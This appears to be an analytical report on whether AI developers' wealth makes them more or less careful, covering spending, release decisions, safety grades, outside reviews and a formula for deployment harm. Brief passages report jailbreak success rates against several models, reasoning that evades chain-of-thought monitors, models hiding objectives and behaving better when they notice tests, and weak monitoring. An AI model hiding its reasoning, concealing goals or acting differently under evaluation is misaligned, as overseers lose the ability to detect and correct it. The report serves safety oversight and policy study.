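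Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* puts OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion, based on an adjusted profit margin that OpenAI showed investors. Dina's figure of $13.5 billion includes share-based pay, which probably explains most of the difference, since such pay was over $2.3 billion in the first quarter. Both losses exceed the quarter's revenue of $10 billion. The Russian news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) points out that comparing this revenue with Anthropic's $17 billion exaggerates Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic counts all of its sales through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.

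Figures for OpenAI's planned spending also vary by source and date. In February 2026, it gave investors a target of about $600 billion for computing by 2030. An internal forecast reported that month put the cost of training and running models at $665 billion. A July presentation put spending on computing power and infrastructure at $856 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the July figure may cover more kinds of spending than the February target, and that partners are financing much of the construction. Even so, $856 billion exceeds the $840 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected from 2026 to 2030, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026).

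OpenAI raised $122 billion in March but was on track to spend it all by 2028. In December it was still trying to close a $20 billion round and had given investors more time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. That may be true, but a lack of investor demand would also have been a reason to wait.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's financial positions therefore differ, although both companies have large cash balances and even larger contracts. Anthropic could pay its current costs from sales but needs growth to pay its future costs, while OpenAI needs new investors to pay for both.

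### Companies with other sources of income

Google and Meta can pay for AI from advertising. According to their annual accounts for 2025, Google's parent, Alphabet, generated about $165 billion in cash from its operations and spent about $91 billion on capital investment, while Meta generated about $116 billion and spent about $72 billion. Most of the capital spending went on servers, data centres and network equipment. These also run search, advertising and social media, and Google rents computing power to other businesses, so the totals do not show how much went into making AI models more capable. Advertising income does not always cover Meta's plans. In October 2026, the company was seeking to raise as much as $95 billion, according to Hindustan Times.

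xAI is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. SpaceX raised roughly $75 billion in its own IPO in June by Observer's count, or $86 billion by that of Hindustan Times. Some of its chips are working for a rival. Once it has delivered all the capacity that Anthropic has ordered, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month. If Anthropic cancels, SpaceX will have to find another customer or use the chips itself.

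Because of such deals, adding up the companies' spending overstates the total. Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and promised $20 billion more, and Anthropic has promised Google at least $114.5 billion for computing. When Google buys a chip and rents it to Anthropic, the chip appears in Google's capital spending and its rent in Anthropic's costs, so adding the two counts the same chip twice. Extra money at Google can also make Anthropic's models more capable instead of Google's own.

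Much less is public about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, DeepSeek estimated that training cost $5.6 million. It multiplied 2.8 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and left out earlier research and experiments. The estimate covers one training run and does not measure how much spare money DeepSeek had.

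### Serving customers and building new models

Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between uses, but its spending gives a rough idea. It spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

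The best evidence of where OpenAI's money goes is its payments to Microsoft. According to audited accounts cited in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025 and classed $10.59 billion of that as research and development. Epoch AI earlier estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training.

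| Developer and period | Serving users | Research, training and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At most 49% | At least 52% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 34% | At least 66% |
| OpenAI, 2024 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 29% | 71% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (payments to Microsoft) | 35% | 62% |
| OpenAI, early 2026 forecast to 2030 | 34% | 66% |

Both companies spend around two-thirds of their computing budgets on research, training and other internal work. At Anthropic, this share rose as the company got richer, which fits the idea that money pays for capability investment. But serving customers also became cheaper over the same period, and Anthropic says a chip shortage limited how many requests it could handle. With more chips, it might have spent a larger share on serving customers.

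### What developers spend on safety

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists safety as a main cost category. Anthropic's main categories are cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing, and OpenAI also has general and administrative costs. Safety spending could be in any of these. Research on how models reason would count as research and development, a filter that screens customers' requests would probably add to the cost of revenue, and a compliance team might be an administrative expense. Outsiders can't work out total safety spending from these accounts, and there is no comparable published total for Google, Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

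The closest available figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6% of its research computing in one week in July. At that share of the $5.93 billion above, safety work would have used about $360 million of computing in half a year. This estimate is crude because one week may not be typical and the $5.93 billion includes internal use that isn't research. It also leaves out salaries. Still, the interest on Anthropic's cash would have paid for nearly three times as much, and chips and qualified researchers were scarcer than money, so a lack of money probably didn't keep the figure down.

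In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured so far on this problem over the next four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing people familiar with the team, that its share had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

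OpenAI was not becoming poorer at the time. Its research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025. The failure of the pledge suggests that new money doesn't automatically reach safety teams, even when a company has promised them a share. It doesn't show that money made OpenAI careless, because other teams wanted the same chips and a poorer OpenAI might have given the safety team even fewer.

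The pledge would also have lost much of its value as OpenAI grew. It covered 20% of only the computing power secured by mid-2023, so if capacity had grown tenfold, the promised amount would have been just 2% of the total. A pledge of a fixed share of all future computing power would have avoided this.

Counts of safety staff are also unreliable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of highly capable future AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His count left out staff who worked on the safety of existing products, and people who moved to other teams may have continued similar work. A company could also hire more safety researchers but give their advice less weight.

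### How much new money buys computing power

Anthropic's operating costs rose by about $13.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Computing accounted for $6.6 billion of the increase, or 48%. Another $3.1 billion went to sales, marketing and partners, mostly as fees to companies that resell Claude. Sales grew faster than computing costs, which fell from 201% to 55% of revenue, according to The Indian Express.

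OpenAI's costs rose by $21.5 billion between 2024 and 2025, and research and development made up 53% of the rise. Payments to Microsoft were half of OpenAI's total costs in 2025.

These figures cover all the money the companies spent, including income from customers. Nobody can trace what a particular funding round paid for. Observer lists Anthropic's stated uses for the money from its IPO, including operating expenses, computing, infrastructure and staff. Safety isn't on that list, though it could come under several of the headings.

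Even with perfect accounts, it would be hard to tell how cautious a company is about releasing a model, because much of the cost of caution is lost income. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each spend $10 billion on computing and build the same model, which will bring in $1 billion a month. One releases it at once. The other spends $50 million on extra tests, which adds 0.5% to its computing bill, and loses $2 billion in sales while it waits two months for the results. The second developer's accounts would show almost the same spending as the first's but lower revenue, which an investor could easily mistake for weak demand.

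## Release decisions at richer and poorer AI developers

A developer's past decisions are better evidence of its caution than its finances are. The table lists six release decisions by developers with very different amounts of money.

| Date | Developer | Decision | Finances at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic | Kept its first Claude model for research | Had raised about $0.7 billion |
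| January 2025 | DeepSeek | Published R1 for anyone to download, with few safety tests | Short of chips |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Gave some testers only days to examine o3 | Had just announced a $40 billion funding round |
| July 2025 | xAI | Released Grok 4 without a safety report | Had just raised $10 billion, half of it debt |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Postponed a free model to test it further | Much the same as in April |
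| April 2026 | Anthropic | Gave Mythos only to selected organisations | Had raised $30 billion in February |

These six cases are not a representative sample. Reporters and rivals look for haste at famous companies, and the companies advertise their own restraint.

### Two decisions at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarises the accounts of eight people, who said staff and outside groups had recently had just days to run their tests. Testers had six months for GPT-4, an earlier model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

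OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations faster, and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation can speed up tests for known dangers, but it is less likely to find new ones. One tester told the newspaper that people had discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months.

Competition explains the change better than OpenAI's finances do, and it is the explanation the sources gave. A shortage of money doesn't explain it, because OpenAI had announced its $40 billion round less than two weeks earlier and was much poorer in 2022, when it spent months on GPT-4. The comparison with 2022 doesn't show that wealth made OpenAI careless either, because it also had fewer close rivals then.

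Three months later, OpenAI postponed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download and run. Altman said the company needed more safety tests because it could not take the model back once published. OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking to see what a malicious user could achieve. It released the original model in August.

When OpenAI delayed its free model, it had the same leaders as when it launched o3 in April, and much the same money and rivals. The main difference was that OpenAI could still add safeguards to o3 after launch, which it could not do with the free model. The delay also cost little income, since the model was free.

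Some former employees put more blame on leadership. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson thinks the problem lies in the companies' culture, deeper than particular rules or laws. More money wouldn't fix that, though it might not make it worse.

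### Grok 4 and the missing report

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, a day after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on X, Elon Musk's social network. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called it reckless to launch the new model without documenting any safety tests. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested it for dangerous capabilities. xAI published some results six weeks after the launch.

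Google also published a safety report late that spring, about three weeks after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Late reporting was therefore not limited to xAI or to developers with less money than Google.

xAI could have afforded the work. Its parent company reports in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a document for investors, that capital spending in its AI business was $12.7 billion in 2025. Fifty more safety researchers at $1 million each would have cost 0.4% of that. Competition probably played a part, since xAI started later than its main rivals, and SpaceX advertises Grok's development as among the fastest in the industry.

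Leadership explains more of what happened next. xAI deliberately offered less restricted versions of its products, including a "Spicy" image mode and an "Unhinged" voice mode. In late 2025 and early 2026, Grok produced many sexualised images of real people, including some of children. One group of researchers estimated the total at about 3 million, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery*.

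xAI said in January that it had blocked such requests, but Reuters found in February that Grok was still making sexualised images of people even after users warned it that they hadn't consented. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. xAI announced a $20 billion funding round that January, while regulators were investigating, so the scandal evidently didn't cut off its money. This fits the theory that slack protects managers from bad news, but it doesn't show that a poorer xAI would have acted sooner.

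Musk's beliefs about AI don't predict his company's behaviour well. He has warned about the technology for years, and in 2023 he signed a public letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful systems.

### DeepSeek's shortage of chips

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was American export bans on advanced chips rather than money. The company released R1 in January 2025. In February, it temporarily stopped customers from adding credit to their accounts because it lacked server capacity.

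DeepSeek's original paper on R1 reported no tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried to get round the model's safeguards with 50 harmful requests and succeeded every time. They suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have weakened R1's safety. But the same attacks worked 96% of the time on Meta's Llama 3.1, even though Meta had plenty of money and chips. They worked 26% of the time on OpenAI's o1-preview.

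DeepSeek reported safety tests in a later version of its paper, published in Nature that September. Such tests use far fewer chips than training a model, so a chip shortage probably didn't prevent DeepSeek from running them before the release, and the tests seem to have been a low priority.

The shortage may also have been a reason to publish models, since a developer that can't serve many customers can still reach them by letting them run its model on their own chips. The developer then can't monitor how they use the model or withdraw it. Liang gave a different reason, that openness attracts talented researchers, and Meta published its models without facing such a shortage.

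### Models that Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but didn't offer it to the public until March 2023. Anthropic said it chose to use the model for safety research, and began deploying Claude once the gap with the best public models had narrowed. The delay gave OpenAI a head start with consumers.

In April 2026, Anthropic had a much larger business and made a similar choice. It gave Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, only to organisations in the Glasswing programme, so that they could repair their systems first. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health services. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026) says that Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models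 within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might release them without similar safeguards.

Amodei counts the Mythos delay among Anthropic's costly safety decisions. He was answering Nathan Calvin, a critic at the advocacy group Encode, who had listed Anthropic's enormous computing deals, its use of Claude to speed up AI research and its weaker promises to pause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the blog thezvi, agrees that the decisions on Amodei's list cost Anthropic a lot, but argues that other considerations forced several of them. Anthropic was also short of chips in 2026, so it would probably have struggled to serve every customer who wanted Mythos anyway.

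Anthropic held back a model in 2022 and again in 2026, though by mid-2026 it had raised about 200 times as much money as it had in 2022. Both times, it believed it was ahead of its competitors. Its competitive position and its founders' views therefore explain the decisions better than its finances do, although money may have made the second delay easier to afford.

Developers may withhold models for reasons other than caution. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, "Model 2", that it had no plans to release. It told reporters that it routinely trains experimental models it never intends to sell, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic did not claim that withholding Model 2 was a sacrifice for safety, so counting it as one would be unjustified.

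### Grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known comparison of developers. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. They used evidence up to 3 June from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their scores on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

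The table lists these scores alongside a rough guide to how much money each developer has. The financial figures measure different things, so they show only which developers have a lot and which have comparatively little.

| Developer | Score | Grade | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | $132 billion in cash and investments |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | More than $73 billion in cash and securities |
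| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Parent generated $165 billion in cash in 2025 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Generated $116 billion in cash in 2025 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Raised under $1 billion when it listed in 2026 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | Parent planned to invest about $53 billion over three years |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Parent's AI business invested $12.7 billion in 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Unpublished |
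| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Raised €1.7 billion in 2025 |

The six developers with large funds or a rich parent company average 1.63 points, while Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral average 0.56. Much of the gap comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose founders started them partly out of concern about AI safety. The other four rich developers average 1.21. In China, Alibaba scores no higher than Z.ai, though it is far richer.

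The score depends partly on how much developers publish, since ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing. Anthropic got a B+ in that area but a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The ranking is different for current harms, the area that includes safety benchmarks, where Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C-, ahead of Meta's D-.

Changes in safety grades since December 2025 don't suggest that new money makes developers safer. OpenAI raised $122 billion in that time and fell from C+ to C. Anthropic also raised tens of billions and stayed at C+. Meta rose from D to D+, largely without outside funding. But the period is only half a year, and a small change in grade may reflect new evidence or a reviewer's mood more than a change in the company.

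The scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out. The institute also campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so companies can reasonably question its neutrality. When SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria in 2025, Google DeepMind responded that the results didn't take all its safety work into account, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind in that rating after scoring half as much nine months earlier, so a company can evidently improve such a score quickly by publishing a better plan.

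### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has examined Anthropic in more detail than the index's experts could. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe from AI-automated research was very low. METR also expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its risk report.

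That August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of serious harm from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

METR reviewed that estimate in October, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right. But it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

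If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, Anthropic's spending on capability reduces its safety margin unless its safeguards also improve. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

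METR confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the acceleration. It thought the most likely cause was Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It also warned that it might have overstated the acceleration, because progress on messier tasks could be slower.

METR reviewed Anthropic at the company's invitation and takes no payment for such reviews. DeepSeek and Mistral have had no comparable review, so METR's findings can't show whether poorer developers are more careful than richer ones.

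### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several developers' safety rules take competitors' actions into account. Some of the promises to delay a model in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) depend on what the company's rivals are doing. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

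| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | To delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
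| A careless competitor is close behind | Nothing specific |

The last row follows from the others and describes the race that people worry about most. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in such cases, but it does not promise to pause.

Its defence is that a careful developer can't make the world safe by pausing on its own. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. But if Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right that a credible promise of caution also slows rivals down, a developer gives up that influence by making a promise that lapses whenever a careless rival gets close.

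In an April 2025 update to its safety framework, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk and said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It promised to check first that the danger had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of the measures in its own framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

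The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported these changes. The blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi) describes Anthropic's new policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time and readers have to trust the company's judgement.

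Some critics connect these changes to money. In *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, itbb argues that Anthropic had a higher valuation each time it loosened its policy. This is true but proves little, because Anthropic's valuation rose almost continuously and its rivals' models were improving over the same years. The essay also points out that in its first policy, in 2023, when it had far less money, Anthropic reserved the right to revise its commitments if others didn't match them.

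The timing of one smaller change looks worse. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic said that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. That may be right, but the timing makes it hard for Anthropic to prove that the launch wasn't the reason for the change.

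### What developers tell investors

American companies must describe the main risks to their business before they sell shares to the public. In October 2026, Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. It also said it couldn't guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

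Anthropic also warned that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models had become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic might become less able to measure how well aligned they were. Anthropic said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

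David Hsu of the University of Pennsylvania told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. But Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

SpaceX described its risks to investors in 38 pages, which covered exploding rockets as well as Grok. The warnings about Grok concerned lawsuits and regulators more than human extinction. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* reports that SpaceX told investors the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes might be harsher than its standard products. SpaceX also said it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexual images.

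This doesn't show that Anthropic is either more dangerous or more careful than xAI, because a careful developer and a careless one could publish the same warnings if they hired the same law firm. Lawyers write these sections partly to protect the company. If investors lose money and sue, the company can answer that it warned them, so it has reason to list every danger its lawyers can think of. As Reuters notes, a warning doesn't mean that the company expects the event to happen.

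The State of AI, a small news site, takes Anthropic's warnings to investors more seriously, because the company could face legal liability for them, whereas it can discuss extinction in an essay with little risk. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* offers some support for this, reporting that SpaceX was much more cautious about data centres in space when it wrote to investors than Musk was in public. Legal liability may therefore make a company more candid about danger, but it doesn't make the company's releases safer.

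Statements about the past are better evidence than warnings about what could happen. SpaceX admitted that it had already lost access to some markets. Anthropic reported that in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated its coding tool to try to break into about 30 organisations.

A company selling shares may also have a reason to sound less cautious than it is. thezvi thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to look like a normal business. Anthropic told investors that any slowdown had to be industry-wide, and that it would lose to rivals if it didn't use AI to improve AI.

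### Do richer developers take more care?

In the index, the richest developers look more careful than the poorest, but the six decisions don't show this pattern. When they had plenty of money, OpenAI and Anthropic each showed restraint once, and OpenAI and xAI each cut corners once. When money or chips were scarce, Anthropic held a model back and DeepSeek released one with little testing. Six decisions by four companies could reveal only a very large effect, and the index covers only nine companies, several of which have rich parent companies.

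Regulation could explain part of the difference in the index. California requires the largest developers, defined partly by annual revenue above $500 million, to publish safety frameworks. Companies therefore have to publish more once they are rich, which improves their scores whether or not they take more care. The institute says the ratings of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai largely reflect Chinese rules rather than the companies' own efforts. But regulation can't explain all of the difference, since Mistral finished last despite being from the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI laws.

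Founders' beliefs probably matter too. The institute says Mistral's leaders often play down the risks of advanced AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they worried about those risks. If investors funded Anthropic because businesses trust a developer with a reputation for safety, its caution helped make it rich, rather than the other way round.

Rich developers are also more visible, because they have more users to find faults and more staff to write reports and answer surveys. This can make them look worse in a list of scandals and better in an index that rewards disclosure. Such an index would give a poor grade both to a small developer that tests its models well but publishes nothing and to one that doesn't test them at all.

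## Separating and measuring capability investment and deployment risk

A better test of whether money makes developers careless would separately measure how much each one invests in capability and how much risk it accepts when it deploys a model. Measuring them separately only makes sense if a developer can change one without changing the other.

### The case for separating them

Training a model doesn't commit a developer to releasing it. The developer can keep the model to itself, offer it to a few customers first, or add filters and monitoring before anyone uses it. These choices change the risk but not what the model can do. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of someone using a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

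Anthropic made both kinds of decision in 2026. In spring it limited access to a finished model, Mythos, by withholding it from the public. In November it released two finished models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but postponed pretraining the next one. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve security and alignment. This delayed a more capable model but left existing products on sale.

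Laws can also target either capability investment or deployment risk. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes rules that restrict developers' computing power or research methods from rules that make them wait longer before releasing finished models. Only the first kind directly slows the growth of capability.

### Where they overlap

A developer can use a model heavily without releasing it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, points out that developers also have internal models more powerful than their public ones. Counting internal use as deployment captures much of the risk missed by looking only at public releases, but it leaves out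 any danger from training itself, which Gan's models include as step hazard.

A more capable model can also weaken existing safeguards. Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to an OpenAI proposal for measuring progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, concedes that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家). A monitor that worked on last year's model may therefore miss more of what this year's model does, even if the developer is just as careful.

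Greater capability may also reduce misalignment. In Anthropic's automated tests, misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2. But Kaplan warns that models have also become better at noticing when they are being tested, so some of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they notice a test.

Some research advances both safety and capabilities, which is one reason safety spending is hard to measure. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer's chips are training or running a model, but the purpose of the research is harder to see. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable, but exempts safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which work counts as safety.

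Release decisions also affect later investment, because income from one model helps pay for the next, especially at developers with little financial slack. Delaying a release affects rivals too. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American developers, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from them. An American developer that withholds a model may therefore slow capability growth in China.

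Separating capability investment from deployment risk works best for judging how carefully a developer deployed a particular finished model. Over several years, it becomes much harder to tell which changes in danger came from the models' capability and which came from the developer's care.

### A formula for harm

A simple formula for the expected harm from using a model is

harm = exposure × hazard per use from capability × safeguard factor.

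Exposure is the number of uses, both inside and outside the developer. The hazard per use is the expected harm from an average use without safeguards. The safeguard factor is the fraction of that harm that remains with safeguards in place, so a lower factor means better protection.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a developer raises money and doubles its model's exposure. A capability upgrade multiplies the hazard per use by 1.5, and better safeguards multiply it by 0.4. Total harm changes by

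2 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.2.

Harm rises by 20%, although the developer takes more care and each use is 40% less dangerous than before. Without the new safeguards, harm would have tripled.

This calculation assumes that each factor stays the same when the others change. Suppose instead that the new safeguards remove 60% of the harm from the old model but only 40% from the new one, which is better at getting round them. The table shows the harm per use, with the old model under the old safeguards set to 1.

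| | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| New model | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The upgrade's effect now depends on the safeguards: it raises the harm per use by 50% under the old ones and by 125% under the new ones. With exposure doubled, total harm rises by 80% instead of 20%. Using the same data, one analyst could blame the extra harm on capability and another could blame it on weak safeguards.

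Exposure can also depend on safeguards. If confidence in better filters led the developer to triple its exposure instead of doubling it, harm would rise by 80%, even if the filters worked as well as in the first example.

An average hazard per use can also be misleading. Most requests are harmless, so a developer that screens out a few dangerous customers may greatly reduce harm while barely changing total use. Researchers should therefore calculate harm separately for internal agents, business customers and the public, then add the results, along with a term for accidents during training.

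### Possible measures

No single figure captures any of these quantities, and a developer could manipulate all the measures in the table.

| Quantity | Measure | Source | Main flaw | Way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial slack | Months of cash after fixed commitments | Accounts and contracts | Depends on expected revenue | Sign large contracts just after the reporting date |
| Capability investment | Computing power used for research | Internal records and cloud bills | Misses gains from better methods | Relabel capability research as safety work |
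| Capability investment | Research staff | Payroll and team records | AI does a growing share of the work | Change job titles or use contractors |
| Capability investment | Measured capability | Time horizons and other tests | Imprecise for the strongest models | Train for the test, or withhold the best model |
| Deployment risk | Days and staff for testing | Release records | Automated tests take less time | Count routine work as testing |
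| Deployment risk | Known problems open at release | Testers' reports | Careful testers find more problems | Search less, or call problems minor |
| Deployment risk | Outside testers' access | Agreements and testers' reports | The developer may ignore the findings | Give access only to harmless material |
| Deployment risk | Internal use before evaluation | Usage logs | Testing itself requires some use | Call ordinary work testing |
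| Deployment risk | Incidents per use | Monitoring and incident records | Better detection raises the count | Stop looking, or add trivial uses |

Researchers could measure slack by dividing a developer's cash by the amount by which its monthly bills exceed its monthly revenue. A developer with $60 billion in cash, $5 billion in monthly bills and $3 billion in monthly revenue has enough cash to last 30 months. If its revenue were $4 billion, the cash would last 60 months. Researchers should apply the same revenue assumption to every developer, such as no growth, and then repeat the calculation with revenue cut by half. The second calculation would also distinguish between developers whose revenue already covers their bills.

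### Why training compute is a poor proxy

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, can be a misleading measure of capability investment. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had overestimated the compute because better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs had.

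Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. That doesn't mean OpenAI had invested less in capability, because it also needed chips for experiments and customers, and researchers had found ways to improve a model with less compute. Total research compute would include those experiments, unlike the compute used for the final training run.

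The gap also matters for regulation. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. A lower threshold would cover more models, but a developer could still improve its methods and stay below it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has instead proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

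| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

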